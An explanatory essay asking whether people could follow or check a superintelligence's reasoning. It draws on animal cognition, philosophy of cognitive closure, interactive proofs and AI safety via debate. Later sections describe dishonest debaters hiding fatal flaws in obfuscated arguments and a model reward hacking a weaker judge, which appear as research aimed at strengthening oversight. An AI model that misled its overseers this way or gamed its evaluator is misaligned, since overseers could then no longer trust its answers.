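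Dogs will also copy actions that have no purpose they could discover. In *Would dogs copy irrelevant actions from their human caregiver?*, Huber, Popovová and colleagues (2018) divided 60 dogs into four groups of 15. The owners got down on their hands and knees and used their noses to touch two coloured dots on the wall, to push open a small sliding door and reach a piece of sausage, or to do both in one order or the other, depending on the group. The dots were 130 centimetres from the door, and touching them did nothing. Of the 45 dogs that had seen their owner touch the dots, 22 touched at least one, compared with 2 of the 15 that had seen only the door opened. All 11 dogs that touched both dots had seen their owner do so.

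Huber and colleagues doubt that the dogs thought the dots helped to open the door, and suspect that they took the whole thing as a social game. Later work fits this fairly well. Mackie and Huber (2024), in *Dogs with prior experience of a task still overimitate their caregiver*, let some dogs learn beforehand which action produced the reward, and these dogs still copied the useless one. *Watched or not* (2024) notes that dogs copy their caregiver more than a stranger, and often do so after they have already got the food. However, Huber, Kubala and Cimarelli (2022), in *Overimitation in Dogs*, tested whether dogs with a better relationship to their caregiver copied more, and the overall result was not significant.

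Humans also copy useless actions. Children do so more faithfully than dogs, while great apes in comparable tests ignored such actions. People who carry out a plan the size of a phone book because they trust or fear its author are therefore doing something quite ordinary. But like the dogs at the dots, they may be unable to tell which steps matter. The economists in Scalzi's story refused to copy the formula blindly, but they had the same problem, because they didn't know which parts they could safely change.

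### Whether humans would be in the dog's position

None of these experiments tested a dog's grasp of vaccination, but we hardly need such a test to accept the first premise. The second premise is much less secure, because it doesn't follow from the definition of superintelligence. A system that beat the best humans by a small margin at every task would qualify, and people can often follow someone who is a little better than they are. A club chess player, for example, usually understands a grandmaster's explanation of a move she would never have found. To accept the second premise, we would need a reason to think that the gap between a superintelligence and people would be as large as the one between people and dogs, or of the same kind.

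Unlike a person, a dog can't ask questions. Some of its trouble at the vet's comes from the lack of a common language, so the example doesn't show how much of its failure to understand comes from missing concepts. The yogurt could write English on its first morning, so people could have questioned it about any step they didn't follow and shown the answer to somebody cleverer. They could also have written the answer down for their grandchildren, which a dog can't do. And a hospital can learn whether a treatment works by comparing the records of ten thousand patients, even if no patient understands the treatment. These are large advantages, but they don't settle whether human understanding has an upper limit.

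People would also have built the system. Dogs didn't make humans, and the influence mostly ran the other way, since people bred dogs to live and work with them. Developers choose what an AI system learns from and which behaviour they reward. They can also save a copy, put it in the same situation a thousand times with small changes, and see what it does. A dog that could test copies of its owner this way would be a good deal better at predicting where a drive would end, provided that the copies didn't behave better when they knew they were being watched.

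But building a system doesn't make its reasoning readable. People bred dogs for thousands of years before anyone knew what a gene was. They kept the animals that herded or guarded well and didn't need to learn how a sheepdog's brain produces herding. Similarly, training a neural network adjusts its weights until the outputs score well. The developers end up with a system that does what they rewarded, at least in the situations they tried, without knowing how it does it. So the makers of a system have some influence over its aims and plenty of opportunity to study it, which no dog has with its owner, but they may be no better able to follow its reasoning than anyone else.

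The second premise also seems to assume that minds can be ranked, with dogs below people and a superintelligence above them. Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, rejects this picture, which he finds in a graph in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* that shows intelligence as a single rising line. He challenges readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, among them an octopus, a parrot, a squirrel and a blue whale. Nobody has a measure for ranking them, because animals have many kinds of cognition, each with its own range. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which is far beyond any person's ability. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept, and that future machines will be different from us without being above us.

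The dog experiments support his factual claims. Dogs followed the pointing gesture and chimpanzees didn't, but the great apes ignored useless actions that many dogs copied. Anyone ranking dogs and chimpanzees on a single scale would have to decide which test counted for more.

Still, "smarter" can have a meaning even if intelligence isn't a single scale. Suppose we score two minds on ten abilities. If the first scores higher on all ten, it comes out ahead however we weight them. If it scores higher on nine and much lower on the tenth, someone who cared only about the tenth would rank the second mind higher, but the first would still be better at the other nine. Superintelligence is defined as superiority at nearly every intellectual task, so applying the definition requires only comparing minds task by task. Kelly expects that nobody will build a single system that does everything better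 than people, because engineers always face trade-offs and a general-purpose design can't outperform specialized ones. That expectation was more natural in 2017 than it is now that one language model can write essays, computer programs and mathematical proofs, but it could still be right.

Even if the weaker of two minds is superior in several ways, it can be helpless when it lacks the concepts that a decision depends on. A squirrel's memory for acorns doesn't help it when the owner of the wood applies for permission to fell the oak. Likewise, a person might judge a joke or a wine better than a superintelligence and still be unable to follow its explanation of its economic policy.

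Kelly also argues that thinking alone will never reveal how cells age, because someone has to do the experiments, and experiments on living cells take time. If so, even a superintelligence would often have to wait for results, and people could watch the experiments and record the results themselves. They might not follow the theory that connected the results, but they would have more evidence to judge by than a dog has in a waiting room.

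### Which parts of the comparison survive

The analogy gives no good reason to believe the second premise, so it doesn't establish that a superintelligence's reasons would be closed to us. But a dog is a real example of a mind that lives with a more capable one, reads its gestures and some of its intentions, and still has no access to most of its reasons. James's terrier also suggests, uncomfortably, that such a mind may not notice anything missing. A person who has used an AI system every day for years and can predict its tone and habits may feel that she understands it, but dogs know their owners in roughly that way and still can't follow a conversation about damages.

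The comparison is of little help in judging whether a system's claims are true, because owners make hardly any claims to their dogs. It is most useful for judging what a system is trying to do, and there it doesn't depend on a difference in intelligence. A traveller who takes a taxi in a foreign city may be cleverer than the driver and know all about cars, but she still can't tell from the first mile whether he is taking her to the hotel. Unlike the dog, she can look at a map, ring the hotel or ask him where they are going. If she can't read the map and has nobody to ring, she can only ask the driver, and one who meant to rob her would give the same answer as an honest one.

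## Whether some thoughts are closed to human minds

The traveller in the taxi could have learned to read a map of the city. Under cognitive closure no amount of learning would help, because the mind in question can't form the concepts it would need. Several philosophers have argued that humans are in this position because of what kind of thing a human mind is. The usual argument is short:

1. Every evolved mind has limits.
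2. The human mind evolved.
3. So some truths lie beyond the human mind.

The linguist Noam Chomsky gave the debate its vocabulary in *Reflections on Language* (1975), which distinguishes problems, which human minds are equipped to solve even if nobody has yet, from mysteries, which will always elude us. He expects mysteries because a mind needs built-in structure to learn anything, and that structure also limits what it can learn. In his view, small children learn to speak from patchy evidence because they are built to expect certain kinds of language, and this would make other kinds hard or impossible for them to learn. If our ability to do science works this way, it will have blind spots too. The philosopher Jerry Fodor reached a similar conclusion, which he called "epistemic boundedness", in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He held that if our nature restricts the concepts we can acquire,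 there will be thoughts we aren't equipped to think.

The fact that evolution gave human brains limits doesn't show that some truths are beyond them. A notation with only ten digits can express any whole number, and a brain with a fixed structure might likewise reach any concept by combining the ones it has. The argument also needs the premise that our limits exclude some concept that some truth requires, and evolution alone doesn't establish that.

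The argument also depends less on evolution than it seems to. A mind designed by engineers would also have one structure rather than another, so by Chomsky's reasoning a superintelligence would have blind spots of its own. Closure matters to people taking a superintelligence's advice only if the advice depends on truths that humans cannot grasp but the system can.

### McGinn's candidate

The British philosopher Colin McGinn tried to supply the missing premise with an example. His *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989) argues that people will never understand how the brain produces consciousness. McGinn holds that what is closed to one kind of mind may be open to another. Armadillos can't do arithmetic and monkeys can't grasp what an electron is, but humans can do both, and electrons are real even though monkeys can't conceive of them. He is sure that some natural property of the brain,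 which he calls P, explains consciousness, and that this explanation is no more miraculous than the one for how the liver produces bile. He then argues that none of our ways of forming concepts leads to P.

A person can know by introspection what a toothache is like, but not how the ache depends on her neurons. A surgeon looking at her brain can see its shape, colour and texture, but not her pain. The senses present things laid out in space, and McGinn thinks that no spatial arrangement could make clear why there is pain at all. Scientists also infer things they can't observe, but he argues that they form concepts of these things by extending what they have observed, as when they think of a molecule as a very small object. Even if they reason more freely, he adds, they need only physical concepts to explain physical data, so they have no reason to introduce P, the property of the brain that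 would explain consciousness.

The reply about inference is less convincing than the rest, because brain researchers have more than physical data. They put a volunteer in a scanner, show her a red light and ask her what she sees. They then have to explain why her reports and her brain activity go together, and McGinn doesn't show that no useful concept could come out of that work. He supports his claim about space by asking readers to imagine a perceptible property of the brain that would remove the mystery, and predicting that they will fail. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, reports that McGinn himself acknowledges that his thesis puts forward an intuition and isn't properly an argument. That is a little harsh on the 1989 paper, which contains plenty of argument, but much of it depends on what readers can't imagine. People once couldn't imagine how dead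 matter could become alive, and biologists have since explained much of it.

McGinn's conclusion would also mean that greater intelligence alone could not solve the problem. He distinguishes relative closure, where some other kind of mind could solve it, from absolute closure, where no possible mind could. If the closure is absolute, a superintelligence could not solve the problem either, so it would have no solution whose reasoning we could fail to follow. If the closure is relative, we would need a different way of forming concepts, not more intelligence in the ordinary sense. McGinn writes in a footnote that our descendants will not solve the problem, however large their frontal lobes become, as long as they form their concepts through perception and introspection.

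In *Too hard for our kind of mind*, a review in the London Review of Books, Fodor wrote that, on McGinn's view, either we aren't smart enough for the problem or we are "smart in the wrong way". He added that these may be the same thing, but they have different consequences here. If we are smart in the wrong way, a system that thought as we do, only much faster and better, couldn't solve the problem either. A system that formed its concepts differently might succeed without being superintelligent.

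### What it is like to be a bat

The best example of closure may be a bat's experience, which the philosopher Thomas Nagel discusses in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974). Bats find their way by echoes, and Nagel points out that a person can study how this works without learning what it is like for the bat. He concludes that some facts can't be expressed in any human language, but that we can still have good reason to believe in them. Bats aren't cleverer than people, so if Nagel is right, closure has no simple connection with superior intelligence.

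The example concerns experience, though, and Nagel is much more hopeful about physics. He writes in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that we might share an understanding of physics with creatures whose senses were quite unlike ours, so long as they were rational and numerate. McGinn quotes the passage at length in *Concepts of the Physical World*. On that view, we could understand the physics behind the yogurt's fusion reactor even if we could never know what, if anything, it was like to be the yogurt. McGinn's candidates for closure are limited in the same way. He later added the self, free will and meaning, none of which comes up in designing a reactor. Such questions would come up if a hospital asked a superintelligence whether a patient in a coma could feel pain.

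### Languages nobody could translate

The philosopher Donald Davidson doubted that we could ever have grounds for thinking that a mind was radically different from ours. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he starts from the idea that minds with the same concepts can translate each other's languages. A wholly alien set of concepts would then belong to a language that we couldn't translate at all. Davidson questions whether we could be entitled to call it a language, because treating a noise as speech means crediting the speaker with beliefs and intentions, often quite subtle ones, and we can hardly do that without translating some of what it says. If we can translate some of it, the speaker isn't wholly alien.

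Davidson considers a way round this. Suppose we can translate the language of Saturn, and the Saturnians can translate the language of Pluto, but we can't make anything of Plutonian. Perhaps enough small differences have added up to a complete one. He replies that we would need to know that the Saturnians really were translating. They might tell us so, but we would have to wonder whether we had understood their word for "translate".

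There may be better evidence than their word, however. Suppose the Plutonians transmit ten pages of unreadable signals, and the next day the Saturnians build a reactor, which they had never been able to do before. If this happened repeatedly, and never after random noise, we would have good evidence that the signals carried instructions. Davidson could answer that a cell also builds things from instructions in its DNA, and nobody thinks that DNA is talking. That seems fair, but people who must judge a system's advice care more about whether its internal signals contain a sound reason than about whether they count as language.

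Davidson also discusses languages we can translate only in part. To interpret a stranger, he argues, we have to assume she is right about most things. If a friend with good eyesight looks at a ketch and calls it a yawl (the two differ in where the smaller mast stands), she probably uses the word "yawl" differently from us rather than misjudging the mast's position. Since an interpreter can always make such adjustments, no evidence could force us to say that a speaker differs from us in her concepts rather than her opinions. He concludes that we could never be in a position to judge that others had radically different concepts.

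This conclusion is about what we could judge, and Nagel objected that the world might contain more than that. In *The View from Nowhere* he imagines people who permanently have the mental age of a nine-year-old. Even if nobody else existed, there would be truths they couldn't understand, and other beings might understand truths that we can't. The essay *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist* uses the example of a child to show that Nagel and Davidson could both be right. A nine-year-old speaks English, which has the words to state the theory of relativity, but she can't grasp the theory. Similarly, there could be truths that a superintelligence could state in our language, using words we know, but that we still couldn't understand.

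Translation may also be the wrong test, because people can learn a language without translating it into one they already know. A two-year-old has no earlier language to translate a lecture on inflation into, but she may be able to understand one as an adult. Hernández Iglesias argues in *Esquemas y rudimentos* that Davidson's principle conflicts with explanations of how people learn languages and how languages evolve. This objection should reassure anyone worried about closure, because it means a system might be able to teach humans a theory that has no English translation.

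Davidson's argument settles little in the yogurt's case. The yogurt speaks excellent English, so people can be confident that it has beliefs and that they can identify many of them. Davidson grants that translation can fail in places, and says that people can make sense of such a failure because translation succeeds around it. A single untranslatable term in the debt formula would be a failure of this kind, and it could be enough to prevent economists from following the formula.

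### Wittgenstein's lion

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him." Just before this line, he describes a traveller in a country with entirely strange traditions, who has mastered the language and still doesn't understand the people. The traveller knows what their words mean, but he can't see what they are up to because he doesn't share the way of life that gives the words their point. Yet people often quote the line about the lion as though it were about minds too alien to understand. Davidson would presumably have responded to that idea by asking how anyone knew that the lion was talking.

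On this reading, the lion is a warning about the question of aim. A system may speak perfect English and still want things that would never occur to an English speaker, and its fluency would make this easier to overlook. The remark gives much less support to cognitive closure. The lion isn't cleverer than we are, and Wittgenstein doesn't show that the traveller would still be unable to understand the people after thirty years in the country. Zoologists have also learned a fair amount about what lions want by watching them, without any conversation.

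### Calculating without picturing

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue that McGinn confuses two limits on a mind. A mind is psychologically closed to a theory if it could never grasp it intuitively, even with the theory in hand, which is sometimes all people mean when they say a theory is beyond them. The more serious limit is representational closure. A mind is representationally closed to a property if it could never produce the true theory of that property. A mind can have either limit without the other. Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy makes intuitive sense but is false. A true theory might make no intuitive sense to anyone, and scientists could still write it down, test it and use it, much as mathematicians handle infinity in equations while struggling to picture infinite space.

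Vlerick and Boudry then point out that McGinn's evidence is mostly bewilderment. He describes heads that spin and explanations that seem bizarre, which would show psychological closure at most. Scientists have overturned common sense many times, so its protests are a poor guide to which theories people can reach. (They add that they haven't shown the human mind to be open to everything, only that McGinn's argument fails.)

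Their main example is quantum mechanics, the theory of matter and light at very small scales. Consider an ideal apparatus in which a source fires one photon, a single unit of light, at a half-silvered mirror. Two paths lead from there to a second half-silvered mirror, and behind that are two detectors, A and B. For each path to a detector, physicists calculate a number called an amplitude. They add the amplitudes for the two paths and square the total, which gives the probability that the photon arrives at that detector. With the mirrors suitably placed, the calculation goes like this:

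- For A, the amplitudes are ½ and −½. They add up to 0, so no photon ever arrives.
- For B, the amplitudes are ½ and ½. They add up to 1, and 1 squared is 1, so every photon arrives.
- If somebody blocks one path, only one amplitude is left for each detector. Squaring it gives ¼, so a quarter of the photons now reach A, a quarter reach B, and the rest hit the obstacle.

Blocking a path therefore sends light to a detector that was dark before. A student can follow this calculation without having to picture what the photon does. If a textbook misprinted both amplitudes for A as ½, she would notice that the photon was now certain to arrive at both A and B, which is impossible for a single photon.

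Physicists disagree about what the particle does. Some think it takes both paths, in different branches of reality. Others think it takes one path while a wave that guides it takes both, and still others think the question has no answer. They have argued about this for about a century while using quantum mechanics to design lasers and computer chips.

The dispute over how to interpret quantum theory is not evidence of closure. The main interpretations predict the same results for almost every experiment anyone can perform, so people could disagree for lack of evidence even if no concept were missing. One of the interpretations may be correct, and its supporters may fully understand it. McGinn himself suggests that quantum theory may be just within the limits of human understanding. The theory also may not always seem strange. Vlerick and Boudry quote the philosopher Robert McCauley's observation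 that the idea of a moving earth was once just as counterintuitive.

Quantum mechanics shows that people can follow a derivation, and catch errors in it, without agreeing on what it describes. This is encouraging, but physicists built the theory themselves and know which experiments led to which rules. A superintelligence might instead hand over a finished set of equations that gave correct predictions for reasons nobody could work out. Vlerick and Boudry ask for a coherent network of representations that bears on the facts, and a large enough set of equations might meet that standard. People who had it would then possess the true theory, but they might still be unable to tell whether a new equation from the same source belonged in it or was a mistake.

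### A person with enough paper

The theory of computation seems to show that no machine's thoughts are closed to us. In 1936, Alan Turing described a simple machine that could carry out any program, given enough tape and time. He modelled it on a clerk who follows fixed rules with pencil and paper. So if a superintelligence runs on a digital computer, a patient person with enough paper could carry out its program by hand and reach every conclusion it reaches.

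In 1952, Turing played a game of chess by working out his own program's moves on paper, at about half an hour a move. A clerk who had never heard of chess could have done the same job by copying letters and numbers according to the rules. He could have found arithmetic mistakes by checking his work, but he could not have told whether the rules had produced a terrible move or a brilliant one. Bad moves are the errors that matter to someone deciding whether to rely on the program's judgement.

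The clerk, the rules and the paper together may understand chess, but a minister who wanted an opinion would have to ask the clerk, who has none.

The computation would also take a person far too long to do by hand. A typical language model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight to produce each word or piece of a word, so a model with 100 billion weights needs about 200 billion operations. Someone who did one every second without sleeping would need more than 6,000 years to produce the first word.

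The physicist David Deutsch has a more interesting argument for the same conclusion. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that humans are universal explainers, able to come to understand anything that anyone can explain. He compares this to computing. Simple calculating machines can do only certain tasks, but once a machine passes a fairly low threshold, it can run any program, and better machines differ from it only in speed and memory. Deutsch thinks there is a similar threshold for creating explanations and that humans have passed it. If another being thinks faster or remembers more, he thinks we can make up the difference with technology. He considers it an appeal to the supernatural to claim that such a being could understand things we never could, even with that help.

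Deutsch is right that human understanding has gone far beyond anything our ancestors needed, as with the chemistry of stars. But a list of what people have understood can contain only successes, and if some truth required a concept we couldn't form, we might never have noticed that we were missing it. The charge of supernaturalism is also too quick. Electrons are natural even though monkeys can't understand them, and McGinn says the same about P and us. Deutsch would answer that monkeys are below the threshold and humans above it, but the two sides disagree about whether there is such a threshold and whether we have passed it. McGinn also offers a counterexample to the idea that a rational mind can always extend its concepts. He argues that a person blind from birth may be as rational as anyone and still be unable to form the concept of what red looks like. Deutsch could reply that what red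 looks like isn't an explanation, and that universal explainers need only be able to understand explanations.

David Wolpert, a physicist and computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, is much less sure how far human thought can reach. In *What Can We Know About That Which We Cannot Even Imagine?*, Wolpert (2022) asks questions rather than defending a thesis. In an excerpt the Santa Fe Institute published from a version of the essay, he suspects that his dog can't imagine that the can its food comes in was made from processed rocks, or that machines draw the white lines in the sky. A paramecium, a single-celled pond creature, doesn't even have the notion of a question. Wolpert wonders whether something could be as far beyond us as questions are beyond a paramecium.

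He also worries about language, which he regards as perhaps the most important of our "cognitive prostheses", the aids that extend what a brain can do. Human mathematics, like human language, ultimately consists of finite strings of symbols. Either the world happens to suit that form, or we have noticed only the parts of it that do. The worry is reasonable, but a digital superintelligence would share this limit. Everything it stores or outputs is a finite string of zeros and ones, so all of its reasoning could be written down, although a person might study the string for a lifetime and learn nothing.

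Wolpert suggests that we might escape our limits through contact with an alien intelligence, or by building a computer to investigate what we can't comprehend. If people came to understand such a computer's report, the truths in it were not closed to them. If they couldn't understand it, they might still learn that the computer had found something, because it could use the finding to make predictions that no human theory could match. But they would find it hard to tell whether they lacked a concept they could never form or one that would take them another fifty years.

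### If nothing is closed

The arguments that some thoughts are closed to human minds are strongest for experience and weak for physics, economics and engineering, where people are most likely to want advice. None of the opposing arguments proves that human understanding has no upper limit, though Deutsch could well be right that it has none.

Suppose a superintelligence's economic theory depends on 5,000 new concepts, each building on the ones before it, and a gifted economist can learn one a week. Each concept is within her ability, but she would need 96 years to learn them all. A team couldn't divide the list, because the person assigned the last fifty concepts would need to learn all the others first. If the concepts were independent, a hundred economists could learn fifty each within a year, but none of them would understand the whole theory.

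Technology might shorten the 96 years, as Deutsch expects. The system might also find a simpler version of the theory or teach it better than any human could. But it could also produce a new theory every month, and then even much faster students would fall further behind. After ten years of study, the economists could hardly tell whether they were a tenth of the way through or studying something they could never understand. The government would have had to accept or refuse the formula long before then.

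If a piece of reasoning is too long for people to check in full, but each step is within human reach, they can still examine any step they choose. They might not be able to do this if some of the thoughts are closed to human minds.

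## Checking an answer one could not have found

People can sometimes check an answer without seeing the reasoning that led to it. Suppose someone has to find two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is 8,051. If she tries dividing by the prime numbers in order, she will succeed on the 23rd attempt, with 83. If a friend tells her that the answer is 83 × 97, she can confirm it in one line, because 83 × 100 is 8,300 and subtracting 3 × 83 leaves 8,051. She doesn't have to know how he found the factors. He may have guessed them, or he may have noticed that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7).

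A certificate is extra information that lets a weaker checker confirm an answer it could not have found. The prime factors of a large number are an example. A person can factor 8051 by hand in a few minutes, but nobody knows a practical way to factor a 600-digit number made from two large random primes, at least with today's computers. Given the primes, any laptop can multiply them in an instant. The checker doesn't have to trust whoever supplies the certificate, because even if a hostile superintelligence sent the two primes, their product would still be the right number.

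NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly (in polynomial time, so that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question). One example is whether a school can schedule its exams without clashes, because a timetable without clashes proves that it can. If no such timetable exists, the head teacher might have to take somebody's word for it, since nobody knows a short certificate that works for every "no".

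### Asking questions with a secret answer

A checker who has no certificate may still be able to test a claim by asking questions. In the 1980s the computer scientists Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way to do this for graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. Two graphs have the same structure if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. The relabelling is then a certificate that they match, but nobody knows a short certificate that works for every pair of graphs that differ. A powerful prover can convince a weak checker that two graphs differ in the following way:

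1. The checker tosses a coin in private to choose one of the two graphs.
2. She relabels its points at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover says which graph she started from.
4. She compares the reply with her coin toss. If it is wrong, she rejects the claim. If it is right, she plays another round with a new toss and a new relabelling.

Suppose one graph is a ring of six points and the other is two separate triangles. Each has six points and six lines, with two lines meeting at every point. The checker secretly picks one graph, relabels its points and asks the prover which graph the copy came from. Relabelling a ring always gives a ring, so a prover who can recognise the structure answers correctly every time. If both graphs were rings, the copy could have come from either, and the prover could only guess. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰,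 or about one in a million. The test also works for graphs with thousands of points, where the checker might never find the difference herself.

The prover's intelligence doesn't weaken the test, because intelligence doesn't help anyone guess a private coin toss. A correct reply is evidence that the graphs differ, because it is certain if they do and only 50 per cent likely if they don't. After 20 correct replies, the checker has excellent reason to believe that the graphs differ, even though she doesn't know how they differ.

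This is an interactive proof, and its guarantee assumes that the checker does her part properly. If she misremembers her coin toss in one round out of ten, an honest prover has only a 12 per cent chance of a perfect score over 20 rounds. She could lower the pass mark to 15, which an honest prover would reach 99 per cent of the time, but then someone guessing would pass about one time in 48. She could fix this by playing many more rounds. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies interactive proofs to a person deciding whether to accept one language model's answer. Its guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out the check wrongly.

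### Debate before a human judge

Most claims have no test as neat as the one for graphs. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) suggested a method for questions in ordinary language, in which a second AI system looks for errors in what the first one says. Two equally capable systems receive a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and then a human judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. One side's win is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues meant debate mainly as a way to train AI systems to give answers they could defend.

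"AI Safety via Debate" uses the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, says Alaska, and the other, Bob, says Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer, until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Alice loses if she has no answer to that. She also loses if she switches to Hawaii, because she would be admitting that Alaska was not the best answer. The judge hears only one line of argument rather than every consideration about every destination, and the rules give each debater a reason to choose the line on which the other is weakest.

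A debate can be much shorter than the full case for an answer. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 prime numbers below 100, when there are 25. Bob asks her to divide the total between the two halves of the range. She says 15 are below 50, which is true, and 11 are from 50 to 99, where there are only 10. Bob challenges the upper half, and she has to divide it again. However she divides it, if her numbers add up to her total, at least one of them is wrong. After a few more challenges she has to claim that a particular number is prime, perhaps 91, and the judge can see that 91 is 7 × 13. The judge has checked a few additions and one number. If the range went up to a trillion, about 40 halvings would be enough.

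Irving and colleagues generalize this to a theorem that debate, with enough rounds, can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve using a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE is thought to be far larger than NP, and it includes perfect play in the board game Go if the number of turns is limited. The proof relies on writing any such problem as a chain of alternating claims: Alice has a move such that, whatever Bob replies, she has another move, and so on. The debate plays out one path through the chain, and the judge checks the end of it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the number of places in the transcript the judge must consult grows only as the logarithm of the problem's size, so doubling the size adds a fixed number of places.

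The same idea can help with ordinary work. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes two systems, an author and a critic, arguing over a large change to a computer program. The critic says a function gives a wrong result. The author traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes one step, where the program calls a library of existing code. Eventually they disagree only about which version of the library is installed, and the judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the program. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) uses a similar principle to compare AI models on problems too hard for people to assess as a whole. Its judges decide only whether one specific, falsifiable claim is correct.

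The PSPACE theorem assumes optimal play, so Bob must find the false half whenever there is one, however much computation that takes. Irving and colleagues describe the complexity results as analogies, and say that experiments must show whether it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple image classifier that saw only the pixels that two debaters revealed. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent. The debaters could not lie about a pixel's colour, though they could choose misleading pixels.

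### Flaws that neither side can find

Optimal play turned out to be a strong assumption. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) found that in debates between people before human judges, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the problem of obfuscated arguments and had no solution.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with factoring. A computer can find out that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. The quick tests for this build on Fermat's observation that if n is an odd prime, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by n leaves a remainder of 1. For 8051 the remainder is different, so it isn't prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 83 and 97. Suppose Alice says that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the smaller numbers into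 ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob has run the test and knows that she is wrong, but he can't tell which range contains a factor. She divides whichever range he picks into ten more, and they continue until he is challenging her about a single number. That number almost certainly won't be a factor, and the judge will see that she is right about it.

In this example Bob could show the judge the test, but an argument about the economy may have no such test. If the judge then rules for Alice whenever Bob can't locate an error, she can win with a false argument that is complicated enough. If he rules against her on Bob's suspicion alone, long honest arguments will lose too. Writing out every step doesn't solve the problem either. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument that is short in a form an AI system can check may still be impossibly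 long in a form a person can judge.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose different rules, which they call prover-estimator debate. Alice still divides her claim into smaller ones, but Bob now estimates how likely these are to be true, both singly and together, instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks an estimate and says whether it is too high or too low. If she is right, she earns a reward whose size depends on how far off Bob was.

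Suppose for simplicity that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor. Bob gives each of Alice's ten claims a 90 per cent chance of being true but adds that they can't all be true, so his estimate for her overall claim is zero. Alice would have to find a range where 90 per cent is clearly wrong to show that he has made a mistake. But she doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will probably pick a range that doesn't contain one, where Bob is off by only ten percentage points. So she can't confuse Bob with a flaw that she can't find herself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that wins on average if she is dishonest. They also prove that his strategy needs computation comparable to hers, as long as she divides each claim into only a few parts.

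Their guarantee holds for an honest Alice only if she can answer all the smaller claims her argument depends on and the argument is stable, which means that small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. Suppose 200 out of 300 studies find that a drug works, and each study has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. Even if errors tend to occur together, the chance that they overturn the majority is at most about 4 per cent. By contrast, suppose an argument needs all of its 100 steps. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and no two are ever wrong together, one of them is certain to be wrong. If Alice can't find a stable way to divide her argument, the rules require rejecting it even if it is correct.

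The theorem had an error in an earlier version of the paper because of how that version defined stability. Three of the current authors found and corrected it.

### How judges have done in experiments

Experimenters can test debate only on questions whose answers they know and the judges don't. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues asked questions about passages of text that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. Debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges choose the right answer, and helped more than consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer. However, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate has less of an advantage when the judges can see the passage too. Some of the benefit probably came from debaters quoting the passage. This makes the result less relevant to a superintelligence,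 whose advantage over people would go beyond having read text that they hadn't.

Elasky and colleagues showed their judges the whole problem. A stronger model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, a critic said whether it agreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of the five pairs of models they tried, debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with consultancy, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. Debate made no measurable difference in the other two pairs, where the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge became less careful. In one pair, the judge had worked through the problem itself in at least 67 per cent of its correct verdicts when there was no critic, but in at most 31 per cent when there was one, and it summarized the critic's opinion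 instead of checking it. Further rounds of argument after the critic's first statement had no measurable effect in any pair.

In a larger study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for five versions of an experiment about little-known science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. In the basic version, each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. In the consultancy version, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

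Debate did improve participants' accuracy, but the gain is less impressive given their low starting point. The researchers had arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the topic, and a group that began at 41 per cent would have reached 50 by guessing at random. Combining participants' votes and giving more weight to confident ones raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Letting participants discuss the debate with each other afterwards did not raise it further. When language models were the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0, though this fall was not statistically significant.

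In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested debate as a training method. A model learned to solve mathematics problems, and its only reward was the approval of a weaker model acting as judge. Without a critic, its accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then declined, even as the judge approved more of its answers. The model was learning to get the judge's approval instead of solving the problems, which researchers call reward hacking. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and held up for much longer. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent.

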